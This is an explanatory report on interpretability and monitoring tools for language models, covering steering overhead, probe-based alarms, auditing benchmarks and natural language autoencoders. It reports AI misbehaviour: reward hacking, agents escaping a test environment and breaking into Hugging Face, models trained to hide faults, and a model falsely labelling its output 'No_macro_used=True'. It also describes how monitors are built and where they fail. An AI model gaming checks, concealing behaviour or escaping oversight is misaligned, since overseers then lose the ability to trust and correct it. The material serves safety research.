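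Saved activations also take up memory. Desai and colleagues calculate that 1,500 tokens take about 2 GB in a model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte numbers per token at each layer, or 5.9 GB if the software also saves the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers. A dashboard that needs only a probe score can discard each activation after computing the score and keep only that score, one number per token.

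### Combining the scores of many tokens

Suppose a probe scores a 1,000-token reply, giving 10 consecutive tokens 0.9 and the rest 0.05. The average is 0.0585, which almost completely hides the ten high scores. The maximum is 0.9, but a single stray token can raise it, so false alarms become more common as conversations get longer. If one harmless token in 100,000 crosses the alarm threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm in a 20,000-token session is 1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%.

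A running average is a compromise. With pₜ for the probe's score at token t, it might be

sₜ = 0.9 sₜ₋₁ + 0.1 pₜ

If s starts at 0.05, one token with a score of 0.9 raises it only to 0.135, while ten in a row raise it to 0.60. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore ignore a single spike and detect the longer run. The team should choose the threshold using whole sessions of realistic length.

A dashboard that steers can also end up displaying its own intervention. Suppose d has length 1, the screen shows h · d, and the user sets the strength α to 4. If h · d was 1 before the software added αd to h, a hook that reads after the addition shows 5, even if the reply doesn't change. Reading just before the addition avoids this. If the software steers at only one layer, the computation up to that point never receives the added vector, so the reading changes only when the generated text changes.

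### Copying activations from a busy server

Research libraries usually process one batch of texts at a time, while production servers rearrange requests to run faster. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how the company modified SGLang to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. SGLang joins the tokens of unrelated requests into one long list, cuts long prompts into chunks and divides each layer's work among eight GPUs. The software therefore has to record which request and position each activation belongs to, because an error could show one customer's readings to another.

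Goodfire's hook copies activations to a reserved area of GPU memory, which is fast, and adds a short message to a queue. A separate thread reads the message and moves the data to the CPU, so the model doesn't have to pause for that copy. Another thread sorts the activations by request and writes them to disk.

Goodfire reports processing 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. At that speed, ten such machines could process 3 billion tokens in six hours. The figure applies to reading existing text, where the model can process many tokens in parallel, whereas it has to generate new text one token at a time. Goodfire also left out support for CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that mainly speed up generation. A live dashboard would need both generation and CUDA graphs, so its speed could be very different.

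The company says it also used this system to steer the model's reasoning in real time. According to Latent Space, a technology podcast, one demonstration amplified a "Gen-Z slang" feature across several layers, and the model could still use its tools. Neither account includes a measurement of any slowdown from steering.

### How much steering slows a model down

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, measured the slowdown in vLLM, another widely used inference engine. They ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers on one A6000 GPU, and added vectors of zeros so that the answers stayed the same length. The table shows tokens per second for answers of up to 128 tokens (short) and up to 2,048 tokens (long):

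| Steering | One request, short | One request, long | Many requests, short | Many requests, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 60.6 | 58.6 | 9,194 | 7,244 |
| All layers | 53.3 | 56.8 | 8,991 | 7,074 |
| Three vectors, all layers | 44.4 | 52.3 | 8,307 | 6,854 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise their results for many requests, where steering all layers reduced speed by 12.3% for short answers and 6.5% for long ones. A single user would notice a larger slowdown, because speed fell by 21% for one short answer.

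The additions can't explain this, since 28 layers need only about 43,000 of them per token. Steering one layer added about 1.7 milliseconds per token, and steering the other 27 added only 2.3 more, so much of the delay seems to be fixed overhead in the surrounding software. In a larger model, which takes longer per token, a few milliseconds would be a smaller share of the total. But the unsteered model was also slow for this GPU, whose memory is fast enough to read the weights more than 200 times per second. On a server that reached that speed, an extra 4 milliseconds per token would nearly double the time, so the percentages don't transfer to other servers.

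EasySteer was 11 to 22 times as fast as two older steering libraries on many long requests. For a single short request, it was only 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast, so most of the larger gain comes from how vLLM handles many requests.

According to *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), a fixed vector adds almost no time per token, but each new concept needs its own preparation. The paper's method avoids this preparation by recomputing the steering for each token, which slows generation. A dashboard can prepare its vectors in advance if it has a few fixed sliders, but not if users can type in any concept.

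Steering with SAE features takes longer if the software has to run the whole SAE. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) measured this on four diffusion language models, which revise a whole text in repeated steps instead of writing one token at a time. SAE steering added 5–51% to the generation time, while plain vectors added almost nothing. The 51% increase was in a model that took only 64 fast steps, with SAEs running at four layers. Setting one feature to a fixed value can take much less computation. In an SAE that uses only ReLU, the software can compute that feature's current value from a single row of the encoder matrix. With 4,096 inputs and 16,384 features, this takes 4,096 multiplications instead of 67 million. This doesn't work with a top-k SAE, because the software has to compare all the features to find the largest.

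None of these measurements include the extra tokens the model has to generate if steering makes its replies longer.

### Users with different settings

When a server processes requests together, it reads the model's weights once for all of them. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, this raised the total speed about 150-fold, from 68 to 10,248 tokens per second. Running each user's steering setting separately would lose most of this gain, a far larger slowdown than the steering additions themselves cause.

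The solution is to look up a vector and a strength for each token. If token i belongs to request r, the hook computes

hᵢ ← hᵢ + αᵣdᵣ

with αᵣ = 0 for users who aren't steering. A table with a different vector for each of 1,000 users takes only about 16 MB per layer for vectors of 8,192 numbers. A simpler hook that adds the same vector to every token in the batch would also steer the replies of people who never touched a slider.

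Other interventions need deeper changes to the engine. *Memory Inception* (2026) describes adding a vector to an attention layer's output in vLLM as comparatively simple. The paper's own method instead gives the model extra keys and values to attend to, so its software has to store them separately from vLLM's own and apply the same normalisation and positional encoding as the base model.

### Cached computation that no longer matches the settings

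As a model generates text, the server stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Steering at one layer changes the keys and values in all later layers. If a user moves the slider from 0 to 4 halfway through a conversation, the cache will contain entries computed at both strengths. Desai and colleagues say their method still lets the server reuse this cache, which is an advantage as long as the strength stays the same.

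After the slider moves, the server can keep the old entries or recompute them. Keeping them takes no time, but nobody can reproduce the reply from the final slider position alone, so the log has to record every change and the token where it happened. Recomputing a 10,000-token conversation at 5,000 tokens per second takes two seconds. Dragging the slider through ten positions would trigger 20 seconds of work, so it makes sense to recompute only when the user releases it.

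Recomputing the cache doesn't remove the words the model has already written. If the first half of a reply is gushing, the second half may be too, even after the steering strength is set to 0, because the model continues its own text. A comparison is fair only if both versions start from the same point. EasySteer's demonstration shows steered and ordinary replies side by side. When asked to comfort Alice after her dog had died, a model steered towards happiness called the loss "a very special and joyful occasion".

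Many servers also reuse cached entries between requests that begin with the same text, such as a shared system prompt. If one user's steering affected that text, another user could receive the altered entries. The server can prevent this by storing the steering vector, layer and strength with each entry and reusing the entry only when a request has the same settings. Steering only from the start of the answer also protects the shared prompt, but the steered answer becomes part of the next turn's prompt.

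### What existing dashboards show

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early dashboard for ordinary chatbot users. The dashboard used linear probes to show what the model had apparently inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could edit these attributes and see how the replies changed.

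Most later tools are for researchers and display SAE features. On Neuronpedia, people can look up a feature, read the texts that activate it most and steer some of the available models. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses Neuronpedia's data but starts from a concept. A user types a word such as "interest", specifies whether it means money or a hobby, and sees which layers' SAEs have matching features. The user can then inspect a feature, test it on new sentences and steer the model with it to check whether the output changes as expected.

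The example texts limit what users can learn about rare features. For the features in ConceptViz, Neuronpedia searched 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about five times, which is very little evidence for a label.

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) displays 36,864 features of a small model as a map, so that users can browse without knowing what to search for. GPT-5 mini wrote a description of each feature from 16 example texts, and the map places features with similar descriptions close together. Features in the same cluster therefore have similar descriptions but may behave differently, and a feature with a wrong description appears in the wrong place.

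Silico, a commercial product from Goodfire, runs experiments as well as displaying readings. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, it plans them from a user's research goal and uses tools such as probes, SAEs and causal analysis. According to PulseAugur, a news aggregator that summarized an MIT Technology Review article, engineers can also use Silico to adjust a model's parameters during training. Such changes are harder to undo than steering. Goodfire says its platform can also monitor models in production. These descriptions aren't independent evidence that Silico works well.

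| System | What it shows | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' dashboard | Attributes inferred about the user | Those attributes |
| LM Transparency Tool | Important connections, heads and neurons; likely words at each layer | Prompt, model and importance threshold |
| Neuronpedia | Features with labels and example texts | Test text; steering on some models |
| ConceptViz | Layers and features that match a concept | Concept, test text and steering |
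| Concept Explorer (Marcílio-Jr and Eler) | A map of feature descriptions | Level of detail, grouping and notes |
| Silico (company and press descriptions) | Results of automated experiments | Research goal; parameters during training |

### Better judgement or more confidence

Chen and colleagues tested their dashboard with users, who valued seeing the model's assumptions and felt more in control. The display also helped them notice biased behaviour. However, feeling in control does not show that users judged individual replies more accurately, and people may trust a display that shows high confidence even when the probe is wrong.

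To separate the two, a study needs questions with known answers and some cases where the dashboard is wrong. Participants would judge whether each reply is correct and state how confident they are. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Group | Right when the reading is correct | Right when the reading is wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dashboard | 70% | 70% | 72% |
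| Dashboard | 85% | 45% | 88% |

If the dashboard's reading is correct 80% of the time, people who use it are right in 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 45% = 77% of cases. Their accuracy is 7 points higher than that of the group without a dashboard, and their confidence is 16 points higher. If the reading is correct only 60% of the time, their accuracy is 69%, slightly below the other group's 70%, but they are still more confident. A study that included only correct readings would have shown a 15-point improvement in accuracy.

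Li and colleagues evaluated ConceptViz with a user study and two usage scenarios, and concluded that it helps researchers find and check concepts more efficiently. Deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answer is a different task, and a tool for it would need a test like the one above.

### Monitors that raise alarms

People can't monitor millions of conversations on a dashboard, so companies also use probes to raise automatic alarms. In the November 2026 TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth reports that Anthropic already uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

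Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what the developers intended, such as copying a known solution after being told to solve the problem independently. It reports such behaviour in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks. These rates depend on a broad definition, as the post's examples also include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which a model might do without cheating.

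The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by taking a difference of means between simple, artificial code examples. To check what it represented, they looked for ordinary internet texts that activated it strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use, which suggests that the direction represents something broader than a pattern in code. Goodfire also says that its probes catch cases that language models miss when they read the written reasoning, and that the probes work well beyond their training data. The company sells interpretability tools, so an independent test would be valuable.

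Probes are attractive for this job because they use activations the model computes anyway. Having a second large model read every conversation takes much more computation. But most customers of a commercial service depend on the provider to run probes for them.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a monitor detects 93% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 5.5% of good ones, and one session in 1,000 is bad. Among a million sessions, the monitor flags 930 of the 1,000 bad ones and 54,945 of the 999,000 good ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

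930 / (930 + 54,945) = 1.7%

This share depends heavily on how common the behaviour is:

| Share of sessions that are bad | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 94% |

This monitor would look excellent on benchmarks like Goodfire's, where at least half of the runs contained reward hacking, but it could overwhelm a team that used it on ordinary conversations.

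If one session in 1,000 is bad, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5.5% to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct. Confirming a rate this low takes a lot of data. If a team tests 3,000 good sessions and gets no false alarms, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. With a higher threshold, the dashboard has a lower false-alarm rate but also misses more bad sessions.

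A second check helps more. Suppose a language model reviews the flagged sessions, confirming 90% of the bad ones and wrongly confirming 2% of the good ones. This leaves 837 bad sessions and about 1,100 good ones, so 43% of the remaining alarms are correct. People then have to read about 1,900 sessions instead of 56,000, but the two checks together detect 84% of bad sessions instead of 93%. The calculation also assumes that the second check is equally accurate on sessions the first wrongly flagged. If the same phrases mislead both checks, more false alarms will get through.

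OpenAI uses several checks of this kind, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Activation probes come first, and then reviewer models examine the reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

OpenAI tested this system on recorded activity from July 2026, when its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the developers knew about the incident beforehand, and one replay doesn't show how often ordinary activity would trigger an alarm. In September, the system detected a real incident during training, when a configuration error let a model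 reach the live internet. Business Today reports that the alarm came within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. Both cases tested the whole system, so they don't show how much the probes contributed.

Developers can also use probes during training, but this may make the same probes less reliable as monitors. In an experiment described by Booth, Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open it. With ordinary training, the models learned to open the file almost every time, so Goodfire used a probe to penalise this. Goodfire says the method sharply reduces cheating, but has tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones. A model trained this way might stop cheating, or it might learn to cheat without activating the probe. To tell which has happened, a team needs to keep some probes and behavioural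 tests out of training.

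## Deciding whether the next level is worth its cost

A further test is worth running only if at least one possible result would change what the team does next. Before paying for a test, the team should write down four things:

1. The question, in a form that a result could answer.
2. The access it has to the model.
3. The action it would take after each possible answer.
4. The cheapest test that could change that action.

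If every answer leads to the same action, the team can stop.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model version has a fault that would cost it $50,000 after release. Delaying the release to find and fix the fault would cost $8,000. The expected loss from releasing is $5,000, so without more information the company would release.

Now suppose a set of log-probability probes detects 80% of such faults and wrongly flags 10% of good versions. After an alarm, the chance of a fault is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. The expected loss from releasing is then about $23,500, so the company would delay. The expected cost with the test is

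0.17 × $8,000 + 0.02 × $50,000 = $2,360

where 0.17 is the chance of an alarm and 0.02 is the chance of a missed fault. The probes save $2,640 on average, which is the most the company should pay for them.

The value of the next level depends on the result of the previous one. Suppose the probes raise an alarm, and a causal trace would be right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a fault, with errors unrelated to those of the probes. The trace would lower the expected cost from $8,000 to about $6,200, so it is worth at most $1,800. If the original chance of a fault had been 0.1%, an alarm from the probes would have raised it only to 0.8%. The company would still have gone ahead with the release, so the probes would have been worth nothing.

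Teams rarely know these probabilities well, but rough values are often enough to show that no result could change the decision.

### The cost of each level

The GPU times in the following table are estimates for an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads, using 100 prompts of 1,000 tokens each. They assume one H100 GPU performing 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its nominal peak. A forward pass requires about two operations per parameter per token, so it takes 0.04 seconds for one prompt. A backward pass takes twice as long. For text generation, the estimates assume 5,000 tokens per second across many parallel requests.

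| Method | Passes or generated text | GPU time | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability probes | 100 forward | 4 seconds | Prompts with known answers |
| Gradient times input | 100 forward, 100 backward | 12 seconds | Choice of target |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 5,000 forward, 5,000 backward | 10 minutes | Choice of target and baseline |
| Deletion of each token | 100,100 forward | 67 minutes | Choice of replacement |
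| Linear probe, one layer | 100 forward | 4 seconds | 1,000 labelled texts, 40 GPU-seconds |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE), one layer | 100 forward | 4 seconds | None if published, otherwise about 12 GPU-hours |
| Natural language autoencoder (NLA), 50 tokens per prompt | 100 forward, 2.5 million generated tokens | 8 minutes | None if published, otherwise about 170 GPU-hours |
| Attribution patching, all heads | 200 forward, 100 backward | 16 seconds | 100 matched counterfactuals |
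| Exact patching, all heads | 102,600 forward | 68 minutes | 100 matched counterfactuals |
| Exact patching, every layer and position | 3.2 million forward | 36 hours | 100 matched counterfactuals |
| Stored trace of 20 heads and 30 circuits, per version | 5,200 forward | 3.5 minutes | The same trace of the old version |
| Steering sweep with 20 random directions | 2,700 replies of 200 tokens | 4 minutes | 200 paired texts and a way to score replies |

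The SAE estimate assumes training on a billion tokens, with eight times as many features as there are numbers in the activation. The NLA estimate is scaled down from the 576 GPU-hours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported for the reinforcement learning of a 27-billion-parameter model, and it leaves out the earlier training on summaries. Research software often runs well below the assumed speed, so any of these runs could take several times longer than estimated.

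At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, exact patching of every head costs less than $4, and training an NLA costs about $500. Staff time is usually the larger cost, since writing 100 good counterfactuals could easily take a person a day or more. Developers and researchers seldom publish how much staff time their work takes, but one available figure covers a much broader assessment. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months.

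### Three cases

The four entries look quite different for a closed service, a fine-tuned model and a model that may be hiding something:

| | Closed service answers differently | Open-weight model fails after fine-tuning | Model may have a hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Are its answers to our tasks worse? | Which part of the training caused the failure? | In which situations does the model misbehave? |
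| Access | Outputs, perhaps log-probabilities | Weights of both versions, perhaps the training data | Anything from a chat window to the weights |
| Possible actions | Stay, rewrite the prompt or switch services | Restore the old version, or correct the data and retrain | Release, retrain or restrict the model |
| Cheapest useful test | Stored task prompts with known answers | The same prompts on saved checkpoints | Many varied prompts |

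A customer of a closed service should first check that its own software still sends the same text, including any retrieved documents. If it does, the customer can resend the stored prompts. Sending 100 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $0.20, assuming a price of $2 per million input tokens. If the answers are still right, a shift in the log-probabilities is a reason to test more often, but probably not to switch services.

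If the answers are worse, the customer can switch without knowing why. Token attribution is useful only if the customer would consider rewriting the prompt. Deleting each token in turn costs about $2 per prompt, or $200 for all 100, so it makes sense to start with a few typical failures. The customer can't trace the model's activations, and tracing an open model wouldn't explain this one's answers.

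For the fine-tuned model, restoring the old weights may solve the immediate problem. If the team needs the improvements from fine-tuning, it can look for the point in training where the failure began. If the failure persists once it appears, a binary search over 16 saved checkpoints finds the first bad one in four tests. The team can then inspect the training examples from just before that point, remove the suspicious ones and retrain.

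Goodfire did something similar with open models from Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data and code. According to Ai2, Goodfire traced a loss of safety to individual preference examples, which mark one answer as better than another. Goodfire also predicted changes in behaviour before a full training run and tested targeted corrections.

Reading activations can help when nobody knows what to look for in the data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, Russian appeared in the NLA's descriptions before the user had written "vodka", the most obvious cue, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations, each with a different language, and in all of them that language appeared in the descriptions well before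 the model used it. This suggested that some training examples paired a translated English prompt with an answer in the original language, and the researchers later found such examples. A simple search for prompts and answers in different languages could have tested the idea once they had it.

Mapping the affected attention heads would add little here, because the team would correct the same training examples whichever heads were involved. Tracing might be worthwhile if the team planned to edit the weights directly, but Hase and colleagues found that traced locations are a poor guide to where to edit.

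### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

The choice of test for a model that may have hidden behaviours depends on which methods find them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 sets of tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 known faults, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests.

The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents about a fictional model that behaved this way. They also trained every version not to confess. One form of this training used only examples of good concealment, and a stricter form also penalised confessions.

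An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. In every configuration it could chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in most it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged at least one guess correct. With 16 runs per model, each configuration had 896 runs.

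The most successful tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and return all the replies, an arrangement that Sheshadri and colleagues call scaffolding:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion without the chat format, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, scaffolded | 51.6% |
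| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses activations, but all three require control over the format of the text. Many commercial chat services don't offer that control, so their customers may be limited to results closer to the 35.5% baseline.

The researchers also tested five white-box tools: the logit lens, SAEs, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. How well these worked depended heavily on how the target had been trained. With the weaker concealment training, white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents, but left it at about 34% on models that had learned from conversations. With the stricter concealment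 training, the tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone.

The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and had the stricter concealment training. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Scaffolded text completion did best on models that had learned from documents, with success rates above 80%. That advantage may not carry over to a real fault that developed in another way.

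SAEs did help in one case. Some models criticised AI regulation only when users asked about specific laws. For the version that learned this from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the chat-only agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, while an agent given SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government found it in 8. But other tools did better even here. Activation oracles led to 14 successes, and two of the scaffolded prompting tools led to 15 each.

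Every target in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. An auditor of a real model would have to investigate all ten guesses without knowing whether any was right. The targets learned narrow behaviours through fine-tuning, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make them easier to audit than models whose faults develop more diffusely.

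### Finding one hidden motive with NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported more favourable results for a white-box tool. They tested it on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier study by Marks and colleagues. The model had been trained on documents about a fictional Oxford paper listing 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. It was then trained to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

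An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the model and use combinations of other tools. The agent succeeded if its report showed that the model knew its odd habits exploited biases in reward models, but not if it found only the chocolate habit.

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help, because they revealed individual habits but not the idea that connected them.

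The same study shows when an NLA isn't worth training. When the agent could search only the early training documents, which included the fictional paper, it did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help. It often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. When it could also search the later training data, it spent most of its time there, did worse, and benefited from an NLA. A team with the training data should search the early documents before training an NLA.

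More chat-only runs are another alternative to a new tool. If each run has a 13% chance of success, 17 independent runs give a 90% chance of at least one success. If each has a 3% chance, reaching 90% takes 76 runs. Someone would still have to recognise the right report among the wrong ones, and runs on the same model may all fail for the same reason.

The NLA's own developers produced the NLA result, and they tested only one target model. They also extended an earlier scoring rule to give credit for evidence from activations, because they thought the old rule undervalued it. The change seems reasonable, but it could favour agents with an NLA. The choice of layer also mattered. When an NLA was trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model, its explanations often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to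 choose.

The two studies used different targets, agents and scoring rules, so their success rates aren't comparable. AuditBench also didn't test NLAs. However, both studies found that SAEs gave investigators little help overall.

### Why useful evidence may not help an investigator

A tool that does well by itself may not help the person or agent who uses it. During development, Sheshadri and colleagues tested their tools on 12 models to see whether the tools' output contained clues about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the agent's success rate.

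The agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could choose the first words of the model's reply, it often picked words the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent time investigating those faults. With Petri's transcripts, the agent questioned the target about a third as often as the chat-only agent did, and often tested ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. It found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but found the animal welfare behaviour in 37, down from 60.

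The agent also misread good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Before adopting a tool, a team should compare investigations with and without it, using the same investigator and time limit. The comparison should include some models without faults, so the team can count false alarms as well as successes.

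The team can also use these success rates to judge how much an unsuccessful search should lower its suspicion of a model. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a hidden behaviour. If a chat-only investigation would find the behaviour 35.5% of the time and never raises false alarms, finding nothing lowers that chance to 14%. With a 58% success rate, the chance falls to 9.5%. If the team requires a chance below 5% before it releases the model, finding nothing in either search alone is not enough to justify release, though either search could find a reason to stop it.

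For such a model, the team can start with scaffolded prompting and, if it has access to the training data, search that too. White-box tools are worth adding if the prompts reveal odd behaviour that nobody can explain, or if the team has reason to think the model recognises when it is being tested. The team should then test any suspicion with a prompt that would elicit the suspected behaviour, because a strange feature or description doesn't establish a fault by itself.

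### AI agents as operators of the tools

Agents could save staff time if they could run white-box experiments reliably. SAEScientist-Bench (September 2026), by Tan and colleagues, tests how well agents find a feature that matches a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing. Ten agents each did 20 tasks three times. For each task, an agent wrote test sentences, saw which features the sentences activated and submitted one feature.

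The overall score averages how strongly the feature activates compared with the other features, how well it separates the concept from similar texts, and how well it steers the model. Kimi K3 scored highest among the agents with 65.8, and Claude Opus 5 came second with 65.4, a difference well within the variation between runs. Features chosen by experts scored 85.6.

The largest gap was in steering, where even the best agent, Grok 4.6, chose features that scored little more than half as high as the experts'. But the agents' interface showed only activations and didn't let them test steering before submitting a feature, while some of the experts' features came from public steering presets. The gap is therefore weak evidence about what agents could do if they could test steering themselves.

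Misreading the available measurements is a more direct problem. In the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 sensibly wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English as a test. The feature it submitted had an activation of 3.81 on the Portuguese sentence and 4.50 on the English one, so the test had already shown that the feature was wrong. In another task, GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature that activates on descriptions of symptoms. Its feature had an activation of 70.25 on a medical history without symptoms, but GLM-5.2 treated this as negligible in its report.

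The same agents could also reason well. While looking for a cat feature, Opus 5 found a candidate that activated at 32.92 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" and got 44.00, so it concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and rejected it.

Running more tests didn't guarantee a better score. Kimi K3 tested 32 features on average and Opus 5 tested 80, but they scored almost the same. For now, a sensible arrangement is to let the agent propose and run experiments while a person checks the raw numbers and the controls, which requires software that saves both. AI Engineer describes Goodfire's Silico agent as returning "inspectable results", but doesn't report how often the agent's conclusions are right.

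### Use before release and during training

Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. In one training task, Mythos Preview had to avoid macros (small automated scripts). It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model's written output didn't mention a grader. An ordinary review could have caught the cheating from the false label in the output, but the NLA's descriptions also gave a possible reason for it.

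Anthropic also used NLAs to check whether models recognised safety tests. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour in normal use. Anthropic reports signs of such suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The model never wrote that it suspected a test in the destructive coding transcripts. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

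The researchers got these rates by describing activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagging the transcript if any description mentioned a test. Errors add up over 50 tokens, so if one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, the method would flag about 5% of ordinary transcripts. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were about designing tests.

The method can also miss suspicion. In a blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing, apparently because 50 tokens covered so little of the long replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions. As a check, they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. Measured suspicion stayed the same or fell in all of them, though some of the changes were within the noise. A developer can similarly rewrite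 a suspicious-looking test and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

OpenAI has started to give outside specialists access to activations. On 16 November 2026, it signed agreements with Goodfire and three evaluation organisations, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. In the announcement, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says Goodfire will place researchers inside the company to monitor training runs and look for the causes of problems. The researchers' access includes internal signals from training, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. The aim is to find problems that ordinary monitoring might miss.

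The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. thezvi welcomes the work but thinks it resembles a contract for services more than an independent evaluation. He also argues that the four organisations were given far less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Goodfire also has commercial reasons to value its relationship with OpenAI. IT之家, citing The Information, reports that an OpenAI executive proposed buying the company for more than $5 billion. They didn't reach a deal, partly because Goodfire's managers thought selling to several AI developers might be worth more in the long run. To help other teams decide whether similar access is worth paying for, Goodfire would need to publish how many faults its methods found that OpenAI's existing tests missed, how many false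 leads the methods produced, and how much staff time they took.
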